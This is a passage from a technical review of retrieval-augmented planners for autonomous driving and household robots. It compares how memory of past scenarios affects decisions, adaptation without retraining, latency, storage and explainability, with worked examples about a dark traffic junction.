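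acceleration = a_max × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − ((s₀ + vT)/s)²]

where a_max is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, s₀ is the minimum gap, T is the time that the car should stay behind the other vehicle, and δ controls how acceleration tails off near the target speed. Suppose the car is doing 10 metres per second with a target of 15, and the gap is 20 metres. Let a_max be 1.5 metres per second squared, T be 1.5 seconds and δ be 4. With a minimum gap of 2 metres, the car accelerates gently, at 0.12 metres per second squared. If the language model picks settings with a minimum gap of 6 metres, the same car in the same traffic slows down at 0.45.

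LiloDriver's rule-based driver also predicts how the traffic will move and simulates several options before choosing one, but the memory can only adjust behaviour that this driver already has. If the driver has no rule for taking turns at a junction where the traffic lights are out, even a perfect record of a four-way stop will not supply one, because no combination of gaps, accelerations and braking thresholds can determine whose turn it is.

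A single new record may also have no effect on LiloDriver. If a scenario has too few neighbours and lies outside every existing cluster, DBSCAN labels it as noise, and LiloDriver doesn't search for settings to suit it. One recording of a dark junction could change how DiLu handles the next one, whereas LiloDriver would need several similar recordings before it had separate settings for dark junctions. This is a drawback for rare scenarios, but it also means that one odd recording can't create a new way of driving.

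### Temporary changes to the weights

In *DriveVLA-M0*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) use retrieved scenarios to train part of the planner while it is driving. They start with a trained network that takes an image from the front camera, proposes possible paths and scores each one. To build the memory, they run this network on recorded scenarios and use a simulator to score the paths it chooses on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. If the simulator scores a path below 0.5 out of 1, they add the scenario to the memory.

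The memory is a collection of the planner's own failures. Each entry includes the network's internal description of the scene, the path the human driver took, and the simulator's scores for the paths the network proposed. It also has two embeddings, one for the road layout and one for the surrounding traffic, which the search uses to find similar failures.

If no stored failure has a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the present scene, the planner drives as usual. Otherwise it trains on the retrieved cases before making its plan. It attaches a small number of extra weights to the part of the network that proposes and scores paths, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and updates them three times:

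θ ← θ − η ∇L

Here θ stands for the extra weights and L for the error on the retrieved cases. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so subtracting it reduces the error. The learning rate η sets the step size. The planner then uses the altered network to plan for the current scene, and resets the extra weights before the next one.

The planner uses two sets of extra weights. One learns from cases with similar roads, and the planner relies on it to assess whether a path stays within the drivable area. The other learns from cases with similar traffic and helps assess the risk of collision. A case retrieved because its road has the same bend is therefore less likely to distort how the planner assesses other vehicles.

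Training on a retrieved scenario changes the scores of candidate paths, but the recorded path itself never enters the new plan. For example, if the network once cut the corner on a sharp right turn and the human driver did not, training on that case should raise the scores of wider paths. The planner can then choose a wide path that suits the present turn. In the main test of this design, the driving score rose from 91.0 without memory to 92.3 with it.

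This is technically retraining because the weights change, but each change lasts for only one scenario. It complicates the argument that a memory leaves the validated network unchanged. Engineers can test the original weights thoroughly, but in a difficult scene the planner chooses its path using weights that did not exist until it retrieved its examples.

### Does an example in the prompt work like training?

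DiLu and PersonaDrive don't change any weights when they read an example. But in 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that reading examples can have the same effect as a gradient step. The two are mathematically identical for a simplified network.

Start with a very simple model that predicts an action y from a scenario x by computing W · x. Here x is a list of numbers, W is a list of weights of the same length, and the dot has the same meaning as in the formula for cosine similarity. There are several examples, each with a scenario xᵢ and a correct action yᵢ. The error is

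L = ½ Σ (yᵢ − W · xᵢ)²

where Σ means adding up over all the examples. If all the weights start at zero, one gradient step of size η gives

W = η Σ yᵢ xᵢ

and the prediction for a new scenario x becomes

W · x = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

Now consider attention, the operation that lets a language model draw on other parts of its input. The model computes a key k and a value v for each earlier item, and a query q for the item it is working on. In a simplified version called linear attention, the output is

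output = Σ vᵢ (kᵢ · q)

This is the same formula if each key is an example's scenario, each value is its correct action multiplied by η, and the query is the new scenario. The attention layer then gives the answer that the simple model would give after one step of training on the examples, without any change to the layer's own weights.

For the dark junction, let y be 1 for stopping and −1 for driving on, and let η be 0.5. If we scale each embedding to length 1, the products xᵢ · x are the cosine similarities from the earlier table. With the trained embedding, these are 0.96 for the country crossroads, where the driver stopped, and 0.60 for the green light, where the driver went straight through. The output is 0.5 × 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.18, which favours stopping. With the embedding based on looks, the similarities for the same two examples are 0.80 and 0.96, and the output is −0.08, which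 favours driving on.

A real planner already has some skill, so its weights don't start at zero. If they start at W₀, each example's contribution becomes proportional to yᵢ − W₀ · xᵢ, the model's error on that example. Examples it already gets right have no effect, and those it gets most wrong have the largest effect. We want a record of a rare scenario to have a large effect, but a record of a driver's mistake would have one too, because it would also contradict a good planner.

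This result may not apply directly to DiLu or PersonaDrive. Most language models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average of the values. A second copy of the crossroads record would double its contribution in the linear formula, but in an average the two copies would partly share the weight. A large model also has many attention layers with other operations between them, so its keys and values may not correspond neatly to scenarios and actions.

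A more basic objection is that language models learn mostly from ordinary text. The proof chooses the keys, queries and values that make the formulas match, and von Oswald and colleagues found similar behaviour in small networks trained on problems of this kind. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi argued in 2023 that this evidence therefore doesn't carry over to language models. They also pointed out that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a language model's answer, whereas a sum over the examples is the same in any order.

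Experiments with wrong labels have had mixed results. Sewon Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that giving the examples random labels barely reduced language models' accuracy on many classification tasks. If the models had been taking gradient steps on the examples, wrong labels should have done much more harm. A year later, Jerry Wei and colleagues found that larger models followed examples with reversed labels, while smaller ones largely ignored the reversal. These were text tasks, but PersonaDrive's original model also made little use of examples until it was trained to use them.

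In principle, an example in the input can change a language model's behaviour as much as a training step can, so fixed weights don't guarantee stable behaviour. Engineers have to test a particular model to find out how much a particular example changes what it does.

### How far a bad example can move the plan

Suppose each planner is at the dark junction and retrieves the record of the same junction with a green light. The designs differ greatly in how much they limit the damage this record could cause.

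| Design | What the example alters | Built-in limit |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu | Text that the model reads | A short list of actions |
| PersonaDrive | Images, text and paths that the model reads | None on the predicted path |
| Instructional-video planner | Probability of each next step | A shift of at most 0.1 |
| RealDrive | The path as it takes shape | A weight that falls to zero |
| LiloDriver | Settings of a rule-based driver | The range of settings tried in simulation |
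| DriveVLA-M0 | Extra weights for one scenario | A similarity threshold and three small updates |

The limits on LiloDriver and the instructional-video planner are the easiest to check, because engineers can work them out before the planner is in use. LiloDriver might respond to the green-light record by choosing settings for brisk driving. Those settings could make it follow too closely, but its rule-based driver would still brake for a car in its path. Engineers could test every available combination of settings.

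RealDrive limits a retrieved example's influence less than it appears to. The example has no weight in the final step, but by then it has already shaped the path that the network is finishing. Ding and colleagues tested this by replacing similar examples with random ones. With random examples, the average collision rate was 0.0401, compared with 0.0046 for the same network with no examples. The later steps, which give most of the weight to the present scenario, did not undo the harm.

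DriveVLA-M0 uses a similarity threshold to exclude bad examples rather than limiting their influence. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 let in more poor matches and reduced the driving score to 90.4, compared with 91.0 without memory. The average loss is small, but it could hide a few serious errors. Which records pass the threshold also depends on the embedding. In the version based on appearance, the green-light record has a similarity of 0.96 and would pass. The updates to the weights are small, but the resulting change in the path is not guaranteed to be.

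For DiLu and PersonaDrive, the outcome depends on whether the model detects the difference between the two scenarios. DiLu has some advantage because its record would include the reasoning that the light was green, which the model could compare with the present description. But the list of permitted actions offers little protection, since continuing at the same speed is normal on a clear road and dangerous at a dark junction. PersonaDrive's record would contain an image of the green light and a path straight across, and training rewarded the model for imitating the driving in its examples.

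A strict limit also reduces the influence of good examples. For example, suppose the instructional-video planner's rule were applied to the dark junction, with a network that was never trained on one and gives a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping. Even if every retrieved record shows a driver stopping, the combined probability of stopping rises only to 0.19, and the car drives on. DiLu or RealDrive could change its plan completely in response to the same records, which makes them promising for rare scenarios but also makes a bad record dangerous.

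## Does retrieval help in new scenarios, and does it avoid retraining?

A planner may meet a new scenario with only old records to draw on, as when a car whose memory comes from American cities drives in London. Engineers can also add records of the new scenario and check whether the planner handles the next one like it better. Researchers have seldom tried this, though it is the only way to find out how a recording of one dark junction would affect a car's driving at another. The evidence comes from driving simulators, recordings of real driving and simulated households, and the planner did not control a real car in any of the tests.

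### Old records in new surroundings

Wen and colleagues filled DiLu's memory with 40 experiences from a simulated four-lane motorway, then tested DiLu on that road and on busier ones with five lanes. The simulator gave DiLu the exact position, speed and acceleration of the vehicles. Once a second, DiLu chose to speed up, slow down, hold its speed, or move one lane left or right. A run succeeded if the car went 30 seconds without a collision.

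On the original road, DiLu succeeded in 70% of runs, and GRAD, a planner trained on the same road for 600,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, succeeded in 69%. In the densest traffic, DiLu's success rate fell to 35% and GRAD's to about 10%. DiLu's memories therefore seem to have carried over better than GRAD's training, but DiLu still drove poorly, crashing in about two-thirds of the half-minute runs.

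The test was also very small, with ten scenarios for each road. If DiLu had driven each one once and succeeded seven times, its true success rate could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. Wen and colleagues must have repeated some runs, since ten single runs can't produce the 35% success rate they report, but repeating the same ten scenarios adds less information than testing new ones.

Comparing 40 memories with 600,000 episodes also overstates how quickly DiLu learned. GRAD learned to drive from scratch, whereas DiLu used GPT-3.5, a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. A stronger model, GPT-4, also corrected DiLu's mistakes before they went into the memory.

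Yuan and colleagues tested RAG-Driver in a bigger change of surroundings. They trained it on American driving videos and tested it on 58 pairs of questions and answers about driving in London, with only American recordings in its memory. For descriptions of what the car was doing, it scored 48.9 on CIDEr, the measure of shared wording. A version trained and tested without examples almost completely failed, scoring 5.7. Both versions did far better on American videos, scoring 260.9 with examples and 222.1 without.

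The size of the gap depends on the measure. On METEOR, which gives more weight to meaning, the London scores were 27.5 with examples and 21.6 without. ADAPT, an older system with no retrieval, scored 26.7.

Yuan and colleagues did not test steering or speed in London, and a good description is weak evidence of good control there. A description such as "The car stops because the traffic ahead has stopped" is equally true on either side of the road, but the path of an American right turn, which stays close to the kerb, would be wrong for a British right turn, which crosses oncoming traffic.

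Zhao and colleagues ran a larger closed-loop test of VLADriver-RAG on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around a different safety-critical scenario, and gave the planner a memory of 800,000 records. Retrieval raised the driving score and also increased the share of routes that the planner completed successfully from 66.56% to 70.42%, a difference of only about eight routes. Zhao and colleagues don't separate the routes that resemble the training data from those that are truly new, so the result is stronger evidence that retrieval helps in difficult scenarios than that it helps in unfamiliar ones.

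In simulated housework, a planner can fail because it lacks one simple fact. *P-RAG* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 plan chores from short instructions, such as moving a chilled mug to the coffee maker. The system stores what the planner did and observed in each attempt and whether it completed the task, but is never given the correct answer. When the task was to water the houseplants, GPT-4 without a memory put three plants in the sink and stopped, while GPT-4 with records of earlier attempts also turned on the tap.

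After three rounds of practice on 100 training tasks, P-RAG completed 12 of 85 unseen tasks (14.11%), compared with 6 (7.05%) for GPT-4 alone. The success rate doubled, but the gain was only six tasks. On another 242 tasks, from a set that may overlap with the training tasks, the success rate rose from 17.46% to 18.2%, or about two tasks. In a simpler simulator, it rose from 15% to 16.7%.

A record of a whole task may be too specific to help with a different one. *HIPLAN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides expert demonstrations into milestones, or stages of a task, and stores each with the actions that completed it. The planner retrieves similar tasks to draw up its own list of milestones, then retrieves fragments that match each milestone as it works through the list. Li and colleagues report that it outperformed three other language-model planners on online shopping and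 on 134 text-based household tasks that differed from the demonstrations.

The same division could make driving records more reusable. Crossing a dark junction involves stopping, working out whose turn it is and pulling away when the road is clear. A record from a junction with a different layout might still be useful for working out whose turn it is, even if it is a poor guide to the whole manoeuvre.

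### Adding records of a new kind

DiLu is the simplest demonstration that a planner can improve as its memory grows. With its initial 20 memories, its median run lasted 10 seconds out of a possible 30. Wen and colleagues then added 12 records of successful decisions and 6 of corrected mistakes, without changing any weights, and the median rose to 24.5 seconds. But the new records came from the same kind of motorway driving as the old ones, so DiLu was getting better at a familiar task.

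Yao and colleagues tested a situation closer to the one engineers face when they discover that their cars handle a certain scenario badly. They began with a version of LiloDriver that covered only common driving scenarios, then added four rare types to its memory one at a time. The table shows the scores just before and after each addition, and at the end of the experiment.

| Type of scenario | Before its records | After its records | At the end |
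|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a pedestrian | 42.38 | 45.04 | 46.04 |
| Close to several vehicles | 67.63 | 68.59 | 68.63 |
| Changing lane | 56.42 | 63.27 | 64.54 |
| Crossing a pick-up or drop-off area | 44.50 | 47.45 | 47.45 |

The score for each rare scenario type rose when records of that type were added. In three of the four steps, the scores for the other rare types changed by less than half as much. The exception was adding records of driving close to several vehicles, which raised the score for that type by 0.96 points but also raised the pedestrian score by 1.19 and lowered the lane-changing score by 0.71. The score for common scenarios stayed between 75.42 and 75.65. Overall, these results support the idea that adding an example mainly affects similar scenarios, although averages can hide individual drives that got worse. Lane changes improved most. The scores for pedestrians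 and pick-up areas remained low, perhaps because the memory can only adjust the settings of LiloDriver's rule-based driver.

The collision rate fell from 12.45% to 4.12%, a much larger improvement than the improvement in the scores. These rates probably cover only the four rare types, because the overall scores that Yao and colleagues report alongside them match the average of those types.

Yao and colleagues describe LiloDriver's adaptation as happening at test time but do not state whether they kept the tuning scenarios separate. If they tuned its settings on the final test scenarios, an improvement was almost guaranteed. The test also can't show how traffic would respond to the car's new behaviour, because the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

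P-RAG did better when it could practise on the test tasks themselves. Its success rate on the 85 unseen tasks was 14.11% after practice on other tasks. When Xu and colleagues let it attempt the test tasks repeatedly and store each attempt, the rate rose to 27.4% after five rounds. This would be useful in a household robot that does the same chores every day, but it doesn't show that the robot could do a new chore. P-RAG also didn't always repeat its successes; in one comparison of consecutive rounds, it failed 27.3% of the tasks it had completed in the earlier round.

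LiloDriver's total score on the hard set is also hard to reconcile with the separate scores. It rose from 69.92 to 73.10, just above the 72.68 of PlanTF, a planner that learned by imitating human drivers and has no memory. If the total is a weighted average of the scores for common scenarios and the four rare types, with the same weights throughout, a planner starting at 69.92 could reach at most about 72.3, and only if every rare scenario in the test were a lane change. The total may include other scenarios that Yao and colleagues do not list. Until that is clear, the improvement within each type is better evidence than the narrow lead over PlanTF.

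DriveVLA-M0 also improved with a larger memory. Xing and colleagues used computer-generated scenarios to expand its memory of failures from about 4,000 cases to 10,000, without retraining the underlying network. The driving score rose from 92.3 to 94.1, and the score for keeping a safe margin from other vehicles rose from 95.0 to 98.5. Of the driving results, this comes closest to showing that engineers can improve a planner by giving it more cases, although they still have to produce the cases, and the planner trains briefly on them each time it retrieves them.

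### The training that remains

RAG-Driver's model had to be trained with examples in its input before retrieval was of any use. When Yuan and colleagues trained it without examples and then put examples in its prompt, it produced random strings and invalid numbers, and its scores for descriptions fell to zero. This happened with both the basic and the improved retriever. The London result therefore doesn't show that any capable model can use examples as soon as it receives them.

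RealDrive and PersonaDrive had a milder form of the same problem, since they too had to train with examples before they used them well. In VLADriver-RAG, the training schedule mattered about as much as retrieval. With a simpler schedule, the version with retrieval completed 66.95% of its routes, almost the same as the 66.56% for the planner without retrieval.

"Without retraining" can mean that a planner gets no training for its task at all, or that it gets none after it goes into use. DiLu, P-RAG and HiPlan meet the first, stricter standard because they use released language models without further training. All three choose actions that they can express in words. The planners that produce paths, speeds or steering angles needed training first, probably because ordinary text contains few examples of turning an old path into a new one.

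| Planner | Training for the task before use | Work to add a new scenario |
|---|---|---|
| DiLu, P-RAG, HiPlan | None | Store a record |
| RAG-Driver, VLADriver-RAG | Driving network and retriever | Store a record, though nobody has tested the effect |
| LiloDriver | Network that produces the embeddings | Store several records and search for settings in simulation |
| DriveVLA-M0 | Driving network and retriever | Store a failure, then train briefly each time it is retrieved |

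For a company that runs driverless cars, the weaker standard would be enough. It has to train a driving network anyway, and it wants to avoid retraining and revalidating that network after every power cut. But the evidence is thinnest on this point. Yuan and colleagues added no London recordings to RAG-Driver's memory, and Zhao and colleagues leave updating VLADriver-RAG's memory with new driving records to future work. Both planners can retrieve records while their weights stay fixed, but it is unknown whether either would improve if engineers saved new records after training.

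LiloDriver improves after training, but this takes more simulation. Its rule-based driver has five adjustable settings, covering its position in the lane, the minimum gap, acceleration, braking and the threshold at which it brakes for a hazard. If engineers tried three values for each, they would have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and testing all of them on a group of 20 similar scenarios would take 4,860 simulated drives. No weights change, so this isn't retraining in the usual sense, but it still fits the planner to data. Engineers can fit it too closely to those 20 scenarios, just as they could when training a network.

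DiLu and P-RAG avoid such work because they use much larger models that were already trained. Their results date from 2023 and 2024, and newer language models may need fewer examples or make better use of them. A newer model might also drive better without memory, so retrieval would add less. Researchers therefore need to repeat the comparison with and without examples whenever they change the model.

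### Memory or fine-tuning on the same cases?

Retrieval can improve a planner and still be a poor alternative to retraining, so a better comparison gives both methods the same new cases. Xing and colleagues did this for DriveVLA-M0, using the failures in its memory. They fine-tuned one copy of the planner on these failures for ten passes before the test, then kept its weights fixed. The version with retrieval made its usual temporary updates instead.

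The main score in this test combines five measures:

score = N × D × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the planned path causes no collision and 0 or ½ if it does. D is 1 if the path stays on the drivable part of the road and 0 otherwise. T measures whether the car keeps a safe margin, P is its progress along the route, and C is comfort. Because N and D multiply everything else, a path that leaves the road scores zero however much progress it makes. The table gives averages over the test scenarios, multiplied by 100.

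| Version | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Safe margin | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of the failures | 91.0 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 87.7 |
| Fine-tuning before the test | 91.2 | 98.1 | 94.2 | 88.6 |
| Brief training on retrieved failures | 92.3 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 89.5 |

Fine-tuning made the planner quicker but slightly less safe. Retrieval made it even quicker and reduced collisions, with almost no loss of safety margin. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to training on cases chosen for the current scene rather than on one fixed mixture. That way, a correction for a sharp bend doesn't also have to suit a crowded junction.

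The fine-tuning baseline could have been stronger. Xing and colleagues continued training on the failures alone, but engineers can mix in ordinary driving data to keep a network from forgetting what it already does well. Such forgetting may explain the small decline in the safety measures. The original memory also seems to have come from the network's own training data. If so, the experiment tested correcting old mistakes rather than learning from new scenarios. Xing and colleagues did not fine-tune a copy of the network on the computer-generated cases they added to the memory.

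Another of their results raises doubts about differences of one or two points. When they required a similarity above 0.99 before using a stored failure, very few scenes qualified, so the planner should have performed almost exactly as it did without a memory, but it scored 89.4 instead of 91.0. Either retrieval did great harm in those few scenes, or something else differed between the runs.

Both versions in this comparison train on the failures, so it also doesn't compare memory with training. It shows that temporary, selective training can do better than one permanent round of training. No comparable result exists for planners that only read their examples, such as DiLu and PersonaDrive.

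Xu and colleagues compare P-RAG on housework tasks with HLSM, a system trained on recorded solutions. With all 21,023 training examples, HLSM completed 18.28% of the unseen tasks, while P-RAG completed 14.11% after practising on 100. With only a small part of the data, HLSM completed none, even though it received step-by-step instructions. These results suggest that memory may work better when examples are scarce, and training when they are plentiful. But P-RAG also had GPT-4, which completed 7.05% of the tasks without memory, so the two systems differ in much more than how they learn.

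To compare retrieval with retraining fairly for driving, engineers could take 40 recordings of dark junctions that the planner had never trained on, add half of them to its memory, and fine-tune a copy on the same half mixed with ordinary driving. They would then run both versions in closed loop at the other 20 junctions and at a large set of ordinary ones. If the version with the memory did at least as well as the fine-tuned copy at the dark junctions, and the copy got worse at the ordinary ones, engineers would have good reason to choose retrieval over retraining.

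## How fast can it decide, and how fast can it take in something new?

A planner can be slow to decide but quick to learn. DiLu took several seconds to choose each action, yet it could store a new lesson as soon as a drive ended. Both speeds matter because the car keeps moving while the planner works, and other cars may meet a new scenario before it has been turned into a usable record. Researchers have measured decision delays for many driving planners, mostly on desktop or data-centre processors, but they have timed only some of the steps in turning a new scenario into a usable record.

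### The delay before each decision

A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 13.9 metres every second. The table shows how far it would travel during the delays reported for planners with a memory.

| Planner | Reported delay | Hardware | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu (2023) | 5 to 10 s | Language model reached over the internet | 69 to 139 m |
| RAG-Driver (2024) | About 4 s | One A100 data-centre processor | 56 m |
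| LiloDriver (2025) | 0.4 s for the language model, 0.1 s for retrieval | Not stated | 6.9 m |
| RealDrive (2025), no retrieval | 0.0154 s | Desktop with an RTX 6000 Ada | 0.2 m |
| RealDrive (2025), with retrieval | 0.0246 s | Desktop with an RTX 6000 Ada | 0.3 m |
| DriveVLA-M0 (2026) | At least 0.072 s | One H20 data-centre processor | At least 1 m |

A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop from this speed. With RAG-Driver's delay, it would travel four times that distance before it began to brake.

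The slowest planners are slow mainly because of the language model. It writes its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and DiLu's model reasons at length before choosing an action. In *GridDriver* (2026), a planner without a memory, each token takes about 12 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. At that rate, 200 tokens of reasoning would take 2.4 seconds. A search is much quicker. Chang and colleagues' system takes 15 to 19 milliseconds to produce an embedding and about 10 more to search 100,000 records.

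Ding and colleagues give inconsistent timings for retrieval in RealDrive. The totals in the table imply that retrieval adds 0.0092 seconds, but they also report that the retrieval step alone takes about 0.018 seconds, which would make the total 0.0334 seconds. The caption of their timing chart gives 0.0246 seconds for retrieval alone, which would make the total 0.04 seconds. They may have timed the parts in separate runs, or some of the work may overlap. Even at the highest total, the car would travel only 0.6 metres in that time, so retrieval looks fast enough on that desktop.

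A common deadline is 100 milliseconds, because many driving systems update their plans ten times a second. It is unclear whether DriveVLA-M0 meets it. Xing and colleagues report 15.19 milliseconds for retrieval, 30.79 for running the network and 26.44 for temporarily changing its weights, or about 72 in all. But the planner updates those weights three times, and the 26.44 milliseconds may cover only one update, in which case the total is at least 125 milliseconds. The planner skips these updates when it finds no similar failure in its memory, so it is slowest in the scenes it is most likely to handle badly.

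Newer language models alone have not solved the speed problem. *FactorDrive* (2026), which reasons in several steps without a memory, averages 3.46 seconds on an H100, a more powerful processor than the A100. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026), which consults a memory, takes about 35 seconds to answer a typical query, and its developers recommend it for offline work rather than real-time driving.

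Other recent planners are much faster. *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports a language-based planner that runs ten times a second with reasoning and twenty times without it. GridDriver computes its path in 32.7 milliseconds. It then takes another 153 milliseconds on average to write its explanation, but it plans for later camera frames at the same time. Neither planner uses retrieval. Searching for examples would add little delay, but the model would also need time to process them as extra input.

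Plans per second can also be a misleading measure of delay. A planner that starts on each new camera frame before finishing earlier ones can issue ten plans a second even though each plan reflects the road as it was three-tenths of a second earlier.

### When the simulator waits

DiLu makes one decision per simulated second, but Wen and colleagues report that each decision takes 5 to 10 seconds. The simulator therefore has to pause, with the other vehicles standing still, while the language model runs. A 30-second drive takes two and a half to five minutes to compute.

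Suppose DiLu is at the dark junction and sees a six-second gap in the traffic. In the simulator, the gap is still there when DiLu decides to cross. On a real road, most or all of it would have passed, and the car might pull out in front of the next vehicle. DiLu's success rates therefore measure how good its decisions would be if they took no time. A fairer test would keep the traffic moving while DiLu decides. Open-loop tests don't measure the effect of delay either, because a recording doesn't change however long the planner takes.

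Engineers can also design a planner to give up some accuracy when time is short. *An Open-Source Modular Benchmark for Diffusion-Based Motion Planning in Closed-Loop Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a diffusion planner that has no memory and normally removes noise in ten steps. If an earlier part of the driving software takes too long, the planner can use three steps instead and still meet the 100-millisecond deadline.

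Using fewer steps could be riskier for RealDrive, which also uses ten. With three evenly spaced steps, the weight on the retrieved scenario would be 1, then 0.33, then 0. Current traffic would outweigh the retrieved scenario in only two steps, instead of six. Reducing the number of steps may therefore be unsafe for a planner that uses retrieval, even if it is safe for one that doesn't.

### Fast reactions and slow judgement

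LiloDriver consults its language model only every 15 seconds, so the car does not have to wait for the model's answers. In those 15 seconds, the system's rule-based driver acts 150 times, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 208 metres.

The drawback appears when the situation changes between the language model's decisions. Suppose the model chooses settings for brisk driving on a clear road, and two seconds later a dark junction comes into view. The settings stay in force for another 13 seconds, or 181 metres, so the car may have crossed the junction before the planner looks for a relevant record. If changes come at random moments, the average wait is 7.5 seconds, plus half a second for retrieval and the language model. This total of eight seconds is a better measure of how quickly LiloDriver's memory responds to a new situation than the half second in the table.

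The rule-based driver does keep reacting to traffic. It decides when to brake partly from the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the car's closing speed. If the threshold is three seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour starts braking 42 metres from a stationary vehicle and must decelerate at 2.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If the threshold is two seconds, it starts braking at 28 metres and must decelerate at 3.5 metres per second squared. This threshold is one of the settings the language model chooses, so an outdated choice can affect even the car's protective braking.

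Time to collision also doesn't account for whose turn it is to go. A driver waiting at the side of the dark junction is not on a collision course until they pull out, and by then the car may be too close to stop comfortably.

Consulting the language model as soon as the scene changes would be an obvious improvement, but Yao and colleagues describe only consultations at a fixed interval. By their figures, the system could consult the model every half second. Alternatively, it could track the embedding and consult the model whenever the embedding had moved far enough from its value at the last consultation. An early consultation would still take half a second, during which the car would travel 7 metres. It would also depend on the embedding reflecting the change, and frequent new settings could make the driving jerky.

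### From a new scenario to a usable record

LiloDriver takes 0.2 seconds to update its memory. Most of the work of learning from a new scenario comes before or after that moment.

The system first has to notice that the scenario is new. Chang and colleagues use a distance limit for this, which could miss the dark junction. In the embedding based on appearance, the junction is only 1.41 from the record of the green light, so with a limit of 2 the system would treat it as familiar and not store it. Xing and colleagues screen out near-duplicates to keep the memory small, which could similarly discard the one record with the lights out.

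Next, someone or something has to supply the right action. DiLu's automatic corrections can be quick because no person has to check them. DriveVLA-M0 needs a human driver's path for each entry, and a driverless taxi that stalls at a dark junction doesn't provide one. Engineers would have to find a recording of a person driving through a similar junction, or work out a good path themselves. For RAG-Driver, someone would also have to write a description.

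LiloDriver then has to find settings that suit the new scenario. If each of the 4,860 simulated drives in the earlier example lasted 15 seconds and the simulator ran in real time, the search would take about 20 hours on one machine or 12 minutes on a hundred. Yao and colleagues don't include this search in their timings, so the 0.2 seconds covers saving a scenario but not learning from it.

Engineers also need to test an entry before it goes live, then get it to the rest of the fleet. Chang and colleagues imagine a shared cloud database that answers requests from about 100 vehicles at once. A new record would be available immediately to every connected car, but in the San Francisco outage, the mobile network failed along with the traffic lights. A copy of the memory on board each car would still work in such an outage, although every car would need to download the new record before it met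 the problem.

DiLu, LiloDriver, Driving-RAG and DriveVLA-M0 do not report how long it would take to label a new scenario by hand, check it and distribute it to a fleet. Retraining requires these steps too. Suppose labelling takes one day, checking takes seven and distribution takes one. Adding a new memory entry would then take nine days, while retraining would take 12 if the training itself took about 72 hours, as RealDrive's did. Saving three days would be useful, but the system would still be far from learning instantly. The saving would be much greater if a single new entry needed less checking than a retrained network.

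How much speed matters depends on the scenario. A nine-day delay would be short enough to prepare for the next city-wide power cut but too long to help during the current one. To help on the same evening, the system would have to label, check and distribute a record within hours, while engineers were still working out what had gone wrong.

### Searching a growing memory

An exact search compares the present scenario with the key of every entry in the memory, so doubling the memory doubles the work. RealDrive has 10 million entries, each with a key of 128 numbers, so one search takes 1.28 billion multiplications.

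Approximate search saves time by checking only some of the stored keys. If a system divides 10 million keys into 1,000 equal clusters, it can compare the present scenario with the 1,000 cluster centres and then with the 10,000 keys in the nearest cluster, making 11,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. But the best match may be in a neighbouring cluster, and the search would then miss it. Searching several clusters makes this less likely but takes longer.

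Another method, product quantization, shrinks the keys. It splits each key into groups of numbers and replaces each group with the closest of a limited set of typical patterns. At four bytes per number, RealDrive's keys would occupy about 5.1 gigabytes. With 16 groups per key and 256 patterns for each group, a key would shrink from 512 bytes to 16, and all the keys together to 160 megabytes. But this rounding can erase small differences, so a dark junction and the same junction with a green light could end up with identical keys if only a few numbers distinguish them.

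Removing common records is often the easiest way to speed up search. When Chang and colleagues kept more ordinary driving in the retrieval memory, search time rose from 5.6 to 10.1 milliseconds, while the average distance to the retrieved matches fell only from 3.00 to 2.90. However, they created their larger test memories by interpolating between existing embeddings, and millions of real scenarios could be more varied and harder to search.

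The records can take up much more space than their keys. RealDrive uses the old scenario's lanes as well as its actions, and a full map of 100 lanes, with 50 points each, takes 40 kilobytes. Ten million separate maps would fill 400 gigabytes, more than three times the memory of the desktop that Ding and colleagues used. Records from the same road could share a map, but Ding and colleagues still warn that a large store puts heavy demands on a car's onboard memory.

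Compression can greatly reduce the storage needed. Xing and colleagues reduce the network's description of each scene from about 4.3 million numbers to 4,096. At four bytes per number, the descriptions for 10,000 failures would take up 164 megabytes instead of 172 gigabytes. *PriorEye* (2026), which stores encoded street images indexed by location instead of past scenarios, needs 939 megabytes for about 6.5 square kilometres. At the same density, a city the size of San Francisco (roughly 120 square kilometres) would need about 17 gigabytes.

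A larger or more heavily processed memory isn't always better, even with enough space and a fast search. In *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight*, a program repeatedly reorganizes the memory offline. Accuracy on questions about driving scenes improved for nine rounds and then declined, which the paper attributes to the memory becoming saturated. This was a single series of rounds, so the decline could begin earlier or later in another.

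## Do retrieved scenarios explain the planner's decisions?

A planner with a memory can show people the record it retrieved as well as a path or steering command, and some systems also cite a traffic rule or give written reasons. Any of these explanations could be clear and true without having affected the decision. The evidence on rules and written reasons comes from driving, mostly in simulation or on recordings, while the most thorough tests of retrieved examples come from language-model agents in software.

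### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the car stops at the dark junction, and its screen shows the record of the country crossroads, the Californian rule on inoperative signals, and a sentence explaining that the lights are out and two cars are waiting. A passenger could follow all of this, but an inspector would need to check whether the driver at the crossroads stopped, whether the car is in California, and whether two cars are waiting. Even if all of it is correct, the planner may have stopped only because the vehicle in front did.

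| What the person sees | Is it understandable? | Is it accurate? | Did it cause the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved example | Video and text usually are, embeddings are not | Compare it with the original recording | See whether the plan changes without it |
| Cited rule | Usually, though legal wording can be hard | Check that it is in force and applies here | See whether the verdict changes without it |
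| Written reasons | Usually | Compare them with the scene | See whether the plan changes when someone replaces them |

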